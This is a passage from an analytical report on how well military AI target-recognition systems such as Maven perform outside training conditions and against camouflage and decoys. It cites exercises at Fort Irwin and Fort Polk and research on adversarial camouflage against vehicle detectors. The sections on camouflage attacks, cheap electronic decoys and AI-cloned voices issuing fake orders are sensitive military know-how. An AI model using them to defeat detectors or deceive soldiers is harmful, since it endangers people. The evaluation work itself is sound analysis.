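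Neither Defense One nor Army Times gives the number of targets the algorithm found or how many of its reports were false. If the area held ten real targets and the algorithm found them all, but also raised one false alarm for every 100 square kilometers, 12% of its 82 reports would be real. The same false-alarm rate might hardly matter on one small range, but when the software searches parts of several states, false reports can far outnumber real ones, even if no enemy is trying to deceive it.

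Officials described the targets in later runs in less detail. The sixth run, in January and February 2023, took place in North Carolina, Georgia, Utah and Florida, and included rocket fire in Utah. *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* (Fuentes, 2023), an Army account, claims that participants hit specific targets more precisely, but does not identify the targets or give a hit rate. One photograph shows an airman guiding air support with simulated data, so part of the chain did not start with a sensor detecting a vehicle. Fuentes does not mention decoys or hidden targets.

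### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco makes the strongest claim for Scarlet Dragon, writing that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She writes that the Iraq cell had the support of more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. She based the study on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on watching a development exercise in June 2023.

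The comparison is between the sizes of two cells with similar output. Army Times describes their "workload" as the same. The comparison doesn't include the share of targets that each cell identified correctly. The 2003 cell was also looking for an enemy who could move, hide and deceive, while the corps was firing at practice targets in an exercise.

The headcounts of 20 soldiers and 2,000 people may not cover the same work either. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system, and government agencies supplied much of its imagery. Their staff do some of the jobs once done by people in or behind a targeting cell, so the 20 soldiers did not replace 2,000 people by themselves. The saving in staff may still be very large, since a company can write one program for many cells.

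A smaller staff also has fewer people to spare for doubtful cases. Army leaders want the system to help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared the work evenly and one person handled each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to judge a clear picture of a tank on a road, but it is not much time to request a thermal image of a suspicious launcher and compare it with the original picture.

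The corps arrived at this goal through an early experiment. O'Callaghan told Defense One that his team had set out to count how many targets it could find in an hour, but decided that the number of decisions it could make was a better measure. The team made so many that older computer systems crashed. Counting decisions has an advantage over counting strikes because it includes the decoys a team dismisses. But it also includes the decoys a team accepts, so the total doesn't measure how well the team handles deception unless someone separately scores which decisions were right.

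### From tanks to drones

More recent events have moved away from finding tanks. PEO STRI (2025), the Army office that buys training and simulation systems, reports that the series included an experiment with cloud-based simulation in August 2025. According to Greater Fayetteville Business Journal's *XVIII Airborne Corps concludes exercise Scarlet Dragon, advancing joint force capabilities* (2025), the December 2025 run focused on a single data layer to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers.

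Much of the December work concerned drones and defenses against them. Apache pilots practiced identifying and tracking small drones, and the radar crews tracking the Apaches also followed the drones. A large experimental drone released smaller ones in flight. The U.S. Department of War calls the event a "minimum-risk environment" for new ideas.

Such a run could yield better evidence than the early ones. Because the corps was tracking its own aircraft, it could have recorded their positions independently and compared them with the radar reports to identify missed aircraft and false tracks. The official account reports only that the teams validated their tracking and targeting, and it includes no scores.

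In August 2026 the corps held a planning conference and a sensor evaluation to prepare for the next Scarlet Dragon, scheduled for September. Hocson (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*, reports that more than 50 companies attended. Soldiers flew small drones, some of them fast and low, to find out what each company's sensor could "detect, track and characterize". Characterizing drones comes closest to the problem of deception, because a defender has to know whether an approaching drone carries explosives or is a cheap decoy sent to draw fire. Hocson describes drones that represented threats, and a planned demonstration of a swarm, but no decoys. The corps did want to learn how the sensors complemented each other, which would be the right starting point for a test with decoys.

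Organizers and journalists reported no opposing force using decoys, camouflage or false signals against the AI at these events, from Yuma in 2020 to the sensor trials of 2026. The only known dummy was a target that the organizers wanted the system to hit. Some deception may have taken place out of public view.

### What a hit on a prepared target can establish

The organizers reasonably answer such criticism by saying they were testing something else. "We didn't come out here for a precision fires exercise," Coffman said of Yuma. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy said he had paid more attention to the ten operators passing information at the front of the room than to the video of the targets. Murray told soldiers it was acceptable to fail with immature equipment, because they were learning. At Fort Bragg, the corps likewise presented Scarlet Dragon as a way to improve data and decisions, according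 to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023). Nextgov's *One Army corps sees data education as the foundation of AI-enabled targeting* (2021) calls the spread of data skills a "defining metric" of the corps' tests.

When a target pass takes 12 hours, better recognition is of little use against anything that moves, so it made sense to work on the delay first. Lt. Gen. Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps at the time, judged progress by targeting efficiency rather than software development milestones. Probasco credits this with giving the developers freedom to change direction. It also gave them a strong reason to improve the efficiency that the corps was measuring.

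Officials sometimes claimed more than speed. Kurilla told Army Times in 2021 that the AI significantly increased the "scale, speed and accuracy" of targeting. The area searched and the shorter times support the claims about scale and speed, but he gave no figure for accuracy. O'Callaghan said the system was ready to fight, which was a still larger claim because an enemy in a real war would hide. McCarthy described Project Convergence as a more effective way to run operational tests, which are supposed to show how equipment performs in realistic use.

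Successful shots at a few prepared targets cannot support claims about accuracy, even when no one tries to deceive the system. An algorithm that recognizes only one tank in ten has a 10% chance of succeeding in a demonstration with one tank. To show with 95% confidence that an algorithm recognizes at least nine in ten, testers would need 29 successes in a row, each on a different and representative target rather than on repeated pictures of the same tank in the open.

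Organizers of a live-fire demonstration could test resistance to decoys at little extra cost. They could set out 20 old tanks and 20 inflatables, cover half of each with nets, and withhold the positions from the operators and software engineers. They would then score every report before anyone fired. A system that reported all 40 objects as tanks would have perfect recall but only 50% precision. The test would still be easier than a real fight, because the inflatables would stay where the organizers put them and nobody would adapt after the first shot.

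The corps may already have some of the missing numbers. Cogbill said in 2024 that the corps tests its algorithms every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and sends them back to the companies for changes. According to MeriTalk's account of the talk, he said the results improve every time, but he gave no scores and did not say whether the tests include decoys.

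## Measured accuracy of target recognition outside its training conditions

Few accuracy figures for military recognition software are public. Most concern Maven and come from journalists, without the underlying test reports. Academic researchers document their experiments far better, but they use different models and images.

### Maven and the human analysts

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with XVIII Airborne Corps reached 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Maven's training data was weighted toward deserts, and its success rate dropped in other environments. Developers have continued to revise the algorithms since then, so these figures don't measure the current system's accuracy.

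It is unclear what the testers counted. If they measured recall, Maven would find 24 of 40 vehicles and the analysts about 34. If they asked for labels on objects already found, the figures leave out every vehicle that nobody noticed. In either case, the figures don't cover false alarms. The summary doesn't give the number of images, but even if Maven and the analysts had each judged only 50 objects, a 24-point gap would rarely occur by chance. A bigger concern is that the analysts and the software may not have worked from the same images or under the same time limits.

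Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure for human analysts is therefore unusual, but it covers only one corps.

Accounts of Maven's accuracy in its first deployments differ widely, probably because they measure different things. A week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be correct, since a program that finds 80 of 100 real objects and also raises 100 false alarms has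 80% recall, but more than half of its detections are wrong (44% precision). In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said the early algorithms mistook trees for people and labeled a cloud as a school bus.

With video, testers also have to choose between counting frames and counting objects. A program that detects a person in 60% of the frames scores 60% if the testers count frames, but 100% if they count the person as found after a single detection. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms judged each frame separately, so detections flickered on and off, and the operators in Somalia soon stopped using the algorithms.

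### New terrain and retraining

When Maven's algorithms moved from the desert to the Philippines, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. The objects there were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognize objects in snow. They also failed to recognize tanks that had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use the algorithms to assess strike damage. A wreck that the software reports as a working tank can waste a missile, as a deliberate decoy does.

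Manson gave no sample sizes, and the "accuracy" in the Philippines and the "detection scores" in Ukraine may be different measures, so the size of the drop from the desert figures is uncertain. A system that misses most tanks in snow still has a problem by either measure.

US staff responded by gathering new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that they then pressed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the algorithms overnight. The scores began to rise again, but Manson says the recovery took time and gives no final figure. Kraus writes that by May 2022 the corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and that it passed on 267 on its record day. He does not report how many of those were real.

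The column made retraining easier because many vehicles of the right types were lined up on a known road. An enemy that scatters its tanks in woodland gives the other side fewer images for retraining.

In a milder case, soldiers from XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm performing less well as the weather changed, although it still worked, and that the developers quickly improved it for a wider range of weather. She gives no figures. Soldiers can see when the software starts to miss targets on a range because they know where the targets stand, but in combat a missed vehicle doesn't appear on the screen.

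To prepare for its next new environment, the US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships and train algorithms on them. The team later showed Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, even with an enormous amount of data. On drone boats with only one camera, a drop of ocean spray could interrupt the tracking.

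### A confidence score that stayed at 90%

Soldiers can work around an algorithm's poor performance if they know about it. In a US Air Force test, a target recognition program's confidence scores did not show that it was performing badly.

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which an experimental program received data from two sensors. The first viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and the second was used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With the second sensor, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", he said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

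The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an accuracy measured earlier, so the test doesn't show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. It also can't show how much the viewing angle mattered, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed too. Simpson gave no sample size, and blamed the Air Force for having "fed it the wrong training data".

Recognition programs usually attach a confidence score to each label. Developers can adjust the scores so that labels scored at 90% are correct about 90% of the time, but they can check this only on images they have. If new images look different from those, the scores may stay high while accuracy falls.

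Such an error carries through to later checks. Suppose the 25% is the share of the program's reports that were right. The software puts the odds that a report is right at 9 to 1, when they are actually 1 to 3. A thermal imager then confirms the target, which multiplies the odds by 3.6, as in the earlier example. The software now gives a probability of 97%, but the true probability is 55%. An officer who would fire at 90% and hold back at 55% would wrongly fire, even though the second sensor worked as intended.

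### What a model learns from its pictures

A recognition model can learn the ground around a vehicle along with the vehicle itself. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* using MSTAR, a public collection of radar images from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle. A model scored 99.1% on the full images. When Shaya blanked out the center of every training and test image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, it still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground clutter, so the model could identify a vehicle from its surroundings.

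Shaya then tested the effect of changing the scene, using a newer collection of real radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. After training on about 19,600 images from two simple scenes, the model correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in some 77,800 images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%. The unfamiliar background therefore caused some of the loss in accuracy, but most of the loss remained when the images showed only the vehicle.

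The viewing angle also had a large effect. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help. The drop in accuracy at larger angles makes it plausible that the change of angle caused much of the loss of accuracy in the Air Force test. However, the two tests used different models and targets, and it is a coincidence that the 26% here is close to the 25% in the Air Force test.

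Armies can photograph their own vehicles from every side but often see an enemy's from only a few, which makes another of Shaya's results relevant to them. When most types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, the model classified those few correctly only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The few missing types were mostly misclassified as types that had training images at that angle. If the same happens with military vehicles, the software could label some enemy vehicles as friendly.

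Every image in these tests contained a vehicle, so the scores measure how well a model classifies vehicles but not how well it finds them in a large landscape.

### Experiments with camouflage

Shaya's images included no deliberate concealment. Among recent experiments, the best test of real, physical camouflage is by Stein and colleagues, whose detector scored substantially lower on camouflaged vehicles than on uncamouflaged ones. They used 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones: 93 under foliage, 141 under nets and 69 under multispectral covers, which armies design to work against several kinds of sensor. The photographs came from the web and did not show the same vehicle with and without its cover, so differences in lighting or viewpoint may explain part of the drop.

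Training on generated images of camouflage raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets, but by only 4.4 for multispectral covers, and the 4.4-point gain required extra tuning on real examples. The image generators had probably been trained on few pictures of such covers. Camouflage may therefore stay effective longest when the enemy has few pictures of it.

*ComplicitSplat* (2025) tested a "grass" camouflage pattern on a car in a computer-rendered scene. The average precision of several detectors fell from 0.442 on the plain car to 0.199 on the camouflaged one at a height of 20 meters, and from 0.349 to 0.050 at 24 meters. The detectors performed poorly even on the plain car, and the tested heights, from 12 to 30 meters, are low even for a small drone.

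*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* supplements its edited photographs with a small physical test that used a projector to show the camouflage patterns. The detector missed every sample, meaning that its confidence stayed below a set threshold. In one of the two sets, that threshold was 0.806, and some camouflaged vehicles still produced detections with scores of up to about 0.71. A lower threshold might have recovered these detections, but with more false alarms.

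| Experiment | Images | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya | Real radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types | Natural change: new scenes | 96.8% correct, then 22.8% |
| Stein and colleagues | Real photographs of seven military vehicle types | Physical foliage, nets and multispectral covers | Substantially lower scores on camouflaged vehicles |
| *ComplicitSplat* | Rendered views of a car | Digital "grass" pattern | Average precision of 0.442, then 0.199, at 20 meters |
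| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* | A small number of physical samples | Projected patterns | No detections above the threshold |

The scores use different scales, so the rows cannot be used to rank the kinds of camouflage. None of the four experiments included a decoy vehicle.

### Why snow and decoys are different tests

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, lists environmental effects separately from outside interference, such as jamming, among the things a system must withstand. Unlike the weather, an opponent can try several deceptions and repeat the one that works. An algorithm could therefore score well on average across many kinds of weather and terrain and still fail nearly every time against one well-chosen deception.

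Snow, foliage and steep viewing angles mostly cause an algorithm to miss or misidentify vehicles, whereas a decoy works only if the algorithm recognizes it as a vehicle. An algorithm that struggles in snow may therefore also be harder to fool there. Suppose an area contains 40 tanks and 80 inflatable decoys that the algorithm cannot tell apart. In clear weather it reports 80% of each, or 32 tanks and 64 decoys. In snow it reports 20% of each, or eight tanks and 16 decoys. In both cases, one report in three is a real tank. Retraining the algorithm on snowy images could help it detect more of the tanks, but it would then report more of the decoys too.

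A failure under natural change is still indirect evidence about deception, because it can expose the cues a model relies on. If a model depends on familiar backgrounds, a crew might gain some protection by parking somewhere unusual. Maven's trouble with missing turrets suggests that a crude decoy with a badly made turret might have passed as a tank, but this is an untested guess. The Air Force test involved no spoofing, although Defense One called its result a reminder of how vulnerable AI can be to spoofed data.

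Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged", but this is his informed opinion rather than a measurement.

### Searching more ground than people can

Maven's supporters responded to its low scores by telling Manson that comparing an algorithm with an analyst is unfair, because the algorithm can search areas that no person could cover and then pass what it finds to people for checking. They are right that the volume of imagery is beyond human analysts. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

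An algorithm's wider coverage can easily outweigh its lower accuracy. If the 2024 figures measure recall and targets are spread evenly over the images, an algorithm that searches every image and finds 60% of the targets will find more than analysts who find 84% of the targets in the images they search, unless the analysts can search at least 71% of the images. Even at the 10% reported from Ukraine, the algorithm finds more than analysts who can search less than 12% of the images. False alarms could still outweigh this advantage, and the public figures don't include them.

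Algorithms have also sometimes noticed what people missed. During a live US raid in Somalia, one detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, according to Kraus. Manson told Texas Public Radio about a farmer who walked across a field that US forces were about to strike. The people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him, while the AI spotted him very quickly, and they called off the strike. These stories show that software can help against concealment, but nobody has compared them with a count of the hidden people it missed.

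*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, argued that the military had to use AI in real wars before it was reliable, because the technology could not improve otherwise. The retraining in Ukraine gives his argument some support. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no new accuracy figure.

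Human review corrects only false reports. If an algorithm passes on one-thousandth of Maxar's daily images, a team of about 30 analysts could review them in a day and throw out the decoys they recognized. They would not see a tank that the algorithm had missed under a good camouflage net, because the algorithm would not have passed on that image.

Checks on what the algorithm does report may also be weakening. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that targeting now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check. One officer in her book described accepting the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

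## Exercises against a live opposing force at Fort Irwin and Fort Polk

The published accuracy tests used fixed sets of images, so they didn't include an opponent who could adapt. At Fort Irwin in California and Fort Polk in Louisiana, a resident opposing force fights each visiting brigade for about two weeks and can change its methods when they fail. Soldiers from both sides have described deceiving their opponents there. However, people rather than AI did most of the target recognition, and in the two most detailed accounts the visiting brigade deceived the opposing force.

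### How the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment finds a headquarters

The regiment that plays the enemy at Fort Irwin, nicknamed Blackhorse, prioritizes finding the visiting brigade's command posts. According to Dolan, the regiment copies a sequence from Russian and Chinese doctrine.

The regiment starts its search with two kinds of radio receiver. NESTS detects satellite-based communications, and VROD intercepts FM radio and locates the transmitter. Both only receive signals, so the brigade gets no warning that the regiment has found it.

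Even weak signals can reveal a headquarters. Many Army vehicles carry a tracking system that constantly transmits their position to the network. Soldiers commonly assume that its low-power signal is undetectable, but Dolan says it can be detected. A command post also stays in one place, so analysts have time to study its emissions and identify it.

The analysts then check with a Gray Eagle drone dedicated to this job. A targeting cell refines the location and assigns it to the artillery, which fires simulated rounds. A smaller drone may later assess the damage. Analysts rather than software identify the targets, so a brigade that hides from the regiment has not fooled an AI.

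In May 2020 Col. Scott Woodward, then the regiment's commander, showed what such receivers can reveal by posting an annotated satellite image on Twitter. The image showed the radio emissions of a battalion-sized unit and its supporting forces at Fort Irwin, according to TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*. Woodward was answering a question about camouflage, according to UNDEF's *Así es como se ven las fuerzas terrestres*. He agreed that nets could still help by breaking up a vehicle's outline. But if an enemy could see a unit's emissions like this, he wrote, "it doesn't matter how much camo you have".

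The image supports his warning about being found, but it shows only the start of the regiment's sequence, not whether a drone confirmed any of the positions or artillery fired at them. A false transmitter would presumably appear on such a map just as a real one does, so the visiting brigade could try to mislead the regiment with decoys.

### False command posts

Dolan's false command post, with its working radios, tents and heated mock generator, is meant to pass for a real one at each step of this search. The soldiers who operate it wait several hundred meters away, out of danger, while the real headquarters is disguised as something else.

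Dolan also wants the brigade to defend the site, with air defense teams waiting along the drone's likely route and other troops blocking enemy scouts on the ground. If the enemy cannot get close enough to check the site, he expects them to take its defenses as evidence that it is real and fire without confirmation. But an enemy short of ammunition might just as easily hold its fire.

Dolan gives no measured success rate, but he suggests judging a deception by how the enemy responds rather than by how well the deceivers carry out their plan. He calls the available solutions "unexercised", although an armored brigade had tried something similar at Fort Irwin in July 2024, a year before his article appeared.

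That unit, the 1st Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 3rd Infantry Division, began by measuring its own command posts' emissions. Its electronic warfare platoon mapped them whenever a battalion or brigade command post went out to train, then briefed the commanders, according to Defense One's *How a US armor brigade is applying lessons from Ukraine*. The measurements showed the brigade what the enemy would detect and gave it a pattern to copy.

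The brigade needed a copy because the desert had no civilian signals to hide among. If the regiment detected a cellphone at Fort Irwin, it could be fairly sure the phone belonged to a visiting soldier. Col. Jim Armstrong, the brigade's commander, decided to "bring our own clutter to hide in".

His soldiers put up tents and filled the false post with phones and portable Wi-Fi devices. They added the brigade's actual satellite trailer, which they could spare because the real headquarters was using new Starlink terminals. They also recorded the emissions of their command posts and played them back where they expected the enemy to look, according to DefenseScoop's *Army unit to mature electromagnetic deception tools*.

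Armstrong said the regiment jammed the false post and attacked it with simulated artillery, which exposed the regiment's own position. The deception succeeded by Dolan's standard because the regiment acted on it. But Armstrong is the only source for this account, and neither report includes the regiment's version.

Armstrong later added that enemy fire or contact never forced him to move his brigade command post during the rotation. This is weaker evidence for the decoy, because the brigade had changed its real headquarters' signals at the same time by switching to Starlink, and the regiment may have found the new terminals harder to recognize. He also gave no figure for how often other brigades have to move, so it isn't clear how unusual his experience was.

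He acknowledged that a headquarters with nobody walking around looks suspicious, but that sending soldiers to walk around a false one puts them where the enemy is about to shell. The brigade also struggled to keep planning its deception as the exercise went on. A false headquarters that fools the enemy on the second day may be much less convincing on the tenth if nobody has time to move it or change its signals.

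### Jamming and fake orders

The regiment also deceives visiting brigades. In interviews published in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* in February 2026, the regiment's current and former officers said that brigades were struggling with jamming and AI-generated disinformation.

The disinformation includes fake written orders, memes and imitations of the visiting commanders' voices. The regiment trains the voice software on online videos of speeches and ceremonies, then uses it to issue false orders. The regiment is using AI to deceive people rather than a recognition model, though a soldier who believes a false order might move a unit into danger or call off a strike.

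Col. Kevin Black, who commands the regiment, said, "We've tested it successfully here." He might have meant that a unit obeyed a false order, or only that the software produced a convincing voice. The officers did not say how many false orders they sent or how many soldiers believed them.

They say the regiment has jammers ranging from backpack models to copies of powerful Russian systems, but cannot shut down a brigade's communications completely. Visiting units are supposed to have four ways of communicating, and a new satellite system for the larger headquarters is particularly hard to jam. But the backups are slower and carry less data. A commander used to a digital map that updates positions almost continuously may have to manage with text messages or a crackling voice radio. Decisions then take longer, and the brigade's units attack one at a time, which makes them easier to defeat.

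Jamming can make deception easier, though it is not itself deception. A brigade that cannot send video has trouble comparing a suspicious radio signal with a picture of the place it came from.

Some visiting units reveal their positions through poor emission control of their own drones, which camouflage nets can't fix. The regiment looks for the frequencies their drones use and watches the video. Inexperienced operators don't realize this is possible and leave their own coordinates on the screen, so the regiment can direct a simulated strike at them.

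Practice explains much of the regiment's advantage. Capt. Jake Thomas, who heads its information warfare section, has fought eight to ten simulated battles a year during his seven years with the regiment, or roughly 56 to 70 in total. The regiment also has more jammers and drones than a typical brigade, but fewer armored vehicles.

A visiting brigade gave a much more favorable account of a rotation at Fort Irwin in October and November 2025. According to Williams (2025), in *Black Jack brigade drives Transforming in Contact at NTC rotation 26-02*, the 2nd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division used passive sensors on its vehicles to watch the airspace without giving itself away. Its commander said the rotation proved that the Army had solved the problem of fighting with heavy armor under constant observation. Williams, an officer writing for the Army, gives no losses for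 either side and describes no deception. The regiment and the brigade each had reasons to emphasize their successes, and neither published the numbers needed to resolve the difference between their accounts.

### Thirty-dollar decoys at Fort Polk

The best-known American decoy result comes from an August 2024 exercise at Fort Polk, then called Fort Johnson. The 2nd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division flew 500 miles there by helicopter to fight the resident opposing force, the 1st Battalion, 509th Infantry Regiment, known as Geronimo.

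Geronimo's soldiers use homemade sensors to read the electronic emissions of visiting units. To mislead the sensors, the brigade bought credit-card-sized circuit boards for $30 each and set them to broadcast the names of nonexistent devices, such as "command post laptop", according to Defense News (2024). A group of these names in one place looks like a headquarters to a sensor that reads wireless signals. DefenseScoop's *Cheap electronic decoys providing Army units more flexibility and options on battlefield* (2024) reports that the brigade took the idea partly from Geronimo.

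DefenseScoop reported that soldiers strapped the decoys to small drones. In Defense One's *Army puts new unit loaded with cutting-edge tech to the test* (2024), a platoon commander showed a reporter small bags of the boards and said he planned to hang them in trees and leave. The brigade may well have used both methods.

It brought 250 of them, which would cost $7,500 at $30 each, excluding any drones. DefenseScoop separately reported that it put out about 50 in one defensive operation.

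In Task & Purpose's *‘Trade steel for blood’*, Capt. Charlie O'Hagan, who commanded the brigade's reconnaissance company, explained that the brigade wanted Geronimo to commit its troops against the strongest American defenses instead of the weakest. On the first two nights, a battalion in the south switched on decoys to suggest a movement from west to east.

DefenseScoop reported that the decoys made one maneuvering battalion look like two, while the real battalion transmitted nothing. A search for that battalion by signals alone would have had zero recall and zero precision, because receivers could detect only the decoys. The Army's definition of emission control, quoted in its *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, links silence to deception by including the goal of keeping the enemy from interfering with a deception plan.

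According to Defense News, Col. James Stultz, the brigade's commander, told reporters that Geronimo had used up 50% of its artillery on ground where the brigade had placed only decoys. Maj. Gen. Brett Sylvia, who commanded the division, said he had underestimated how well the decoys would work.

The figure applies to only one of the first fights of the rotation. Stultz did not say whether he meant half the shells, half the fire missions or half the guns, or how many there were. If Geronimo fired four missions, 50% would mean that two were aimed at decoys. He also didn't explain how he knew. The brigade could have tracked the shells by radar or learned the figure from the exercise staff afterwards.

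Geronimo's commander, Lt. Col. Mason Thornal, admitted to Task & Purpose that he had stayed in one place too long, and that one of the brigade's small drones had found him and forced him to move. The article does not report any comment from him on the decoys, so the 50% figure remains the visiting brigade's claim. O'Hagan described a more modest effect, saying the plan had let one battalion hide for some time.

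Geronimo's targeting procedure probably mattered as much as the decoys. According to DefenseScoop's report on the armored brigade, Geronimo would fire at a signal without sending anyone to look. In the sequence Dolan describes at Fort Irwin, a drone would check the site first, so the armored brigade needed tents and a satellite trailer as well as signals. A circuit board hanging in a tree would not have looked like a headquarters on a drone's video, although Fort Polk's pine forest might have hidden the absence of tents and vehicles.

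Despite the decoys, a Geronimo drone locked onto the brigade's real mobile command post during the first week of the rotation. Soldiers used the post as bait to draw the drone toward their counter-drone equipment, Defense News reports. They failed to trap the drone, but they evaded it and avoided a strike.

The division had also made its command posts harder to see. Sylvia told CBS News that ten years earlier his command post had needed ten tents and 40 vehicles. The new one was a fraction of that size, hidden among trees and connected by fiber-optic cable to antennas hundreds of yards away. The division used smaller posts, radio silence and decoys at the same time, so the rotation could not show how much each contributed.

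Soldiers worried about using the trick too often. O'Hagan said the decoys would do no good if they were too obvious. A division spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the 101st guards against similar decoys by checking a signal with another source before shooting, which could be drones, other signal collection, AI or human analysis. The spokesperson did not say how often these checks had caught a decoy. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that interest in the idea has grown since then, and that by October 2026 deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

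### Recognition software and camouflaged vehicles

In the same rotation, the brigade used an Army-made application called Shrike, which runs on a small circuit board attached to a drone. Soldiers first flew the drone over Geronimo's motor pool to scan the vehicles. Sylvia told Defense News that on a later flight, Shrike could recognize a vehicle under a camouflage net from an exposed wheel, bumper or piece of windshield. The software then drafted a request for artillery fire, which a person approved or rejected.

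If it works as Sylvia described, the software can find vehicles under an ordinary net. But it had already scanned the enemy's vehicles in their parking area, which an army might not be able to do in war. Sylvia gave no figures for how many netted vehicles it found, how many it missed or how often it mistook something else for a vehicle. Defense News does not report any trial of the software against Geronimo's attempts to hide.

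The brigade also reported large gains in speed, but the figures don't all measure the same interval. Defense News reports that soldiers could identify a target and send a fire mission in under a minute, compared with 15 minutes before. It also compares that time with an Army standard of five to eight minutes, but the standard includes the time until shells land. O'Hagan told Defense One that another program, Sentinel AI, had cut the time needed to destroy a target from as many as eight minutes to less than one. That program recommended how to aim a gun after a drone had found the target, so it would also recommend how to aim at a decoy if the drone had mistaken one for a target.

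According to O'Hagan, the brigade destroyed 29 pieces of Geronimo's equipment within a day of landing, all with simulated artillery and rockets directed by small drones. He did not say whether software or soldiers recognized the targets. Recall and precision can't be calculated from the 29 kills without knowing how many vehicles Geronimo had in the area and how many missions hit nothing.

Geronimo changed its behavior because of the brigade's sensors. Thornal said his force used several routes at once to disguise its main effort, and moved its tanks two at a time instead of eight together. This made the force much slower. Drones can therefore hamper an enemy even when they don't detect it, and a count of detections would leave out that benefit.

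In every case from the two training centers, the side that claimed success also supplied the evidence.

| Exercise | Attempted deception or concealment | What did the recognizing | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Irwin, July 2024 | Visiting brigade's false command post | No AI reported | Brigade commander said the regiment jammed and fired on it |
| Fort Irwin, reported February 2026 | Regiment's fake orders to visiting units | People | Regiment's commander said tests succeeded |
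| Fort Polk, August 2024 | Visiting brigade's electronic decoys | No AI reported | Brigade commander said half of Geronimo's artillery hit dirt in one fight |
| Fort Polk, August 2024 | Nets over vehicles | AI, with human approval of fire | Division commander said the software could recognize netted vehicles |

### Project Convergence Capstone 5

The Army's largest experiments have also moved to Fort Irwin. Project Convergence, which began in 2020 with the live-fire demonstration at Yuma, held its fifth main event, Capstone 5, from March 10 to April 18, 2025. By then the series covered about 250 technologies. Lt. Gen. David Hodne, one of the project's leaders, stressed that these events are experiments, not exercises (Magnuson, 2025, *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal*).

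The event had two parts, one based at Fort Irwin and the other spread across the Pacific. Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* describes the Fort Irwin scenario, in which American and allied forces had to retake the base from an enemy that had captured it. More than 6,000 people took part in the experiment. *Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* (Enoch and Miller, 2025) divides the action into three parts: the 82nd Airborne Division landed with British and Australian troops, the 1st Armored Division helped break through the enemy's obstacles, and the attackers then defended the ground they had taken.

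This sequence probably limited how much the enemy could achieve, because the defense could begin only if the attack had succeeded. Enoch and Miller do not name the unit that played the enemy. They say participants brought "concealment equipment", but not what it was, who used it or whether it hid anything.

Magnuson reports that AI tools sorted drone video and other sensor data, which the display could bring up when a user clicked on the dot for an enemy tank. None of the published accounts describes a test of whether such a display helps users spot a decoy or makes the decoy more convincing.

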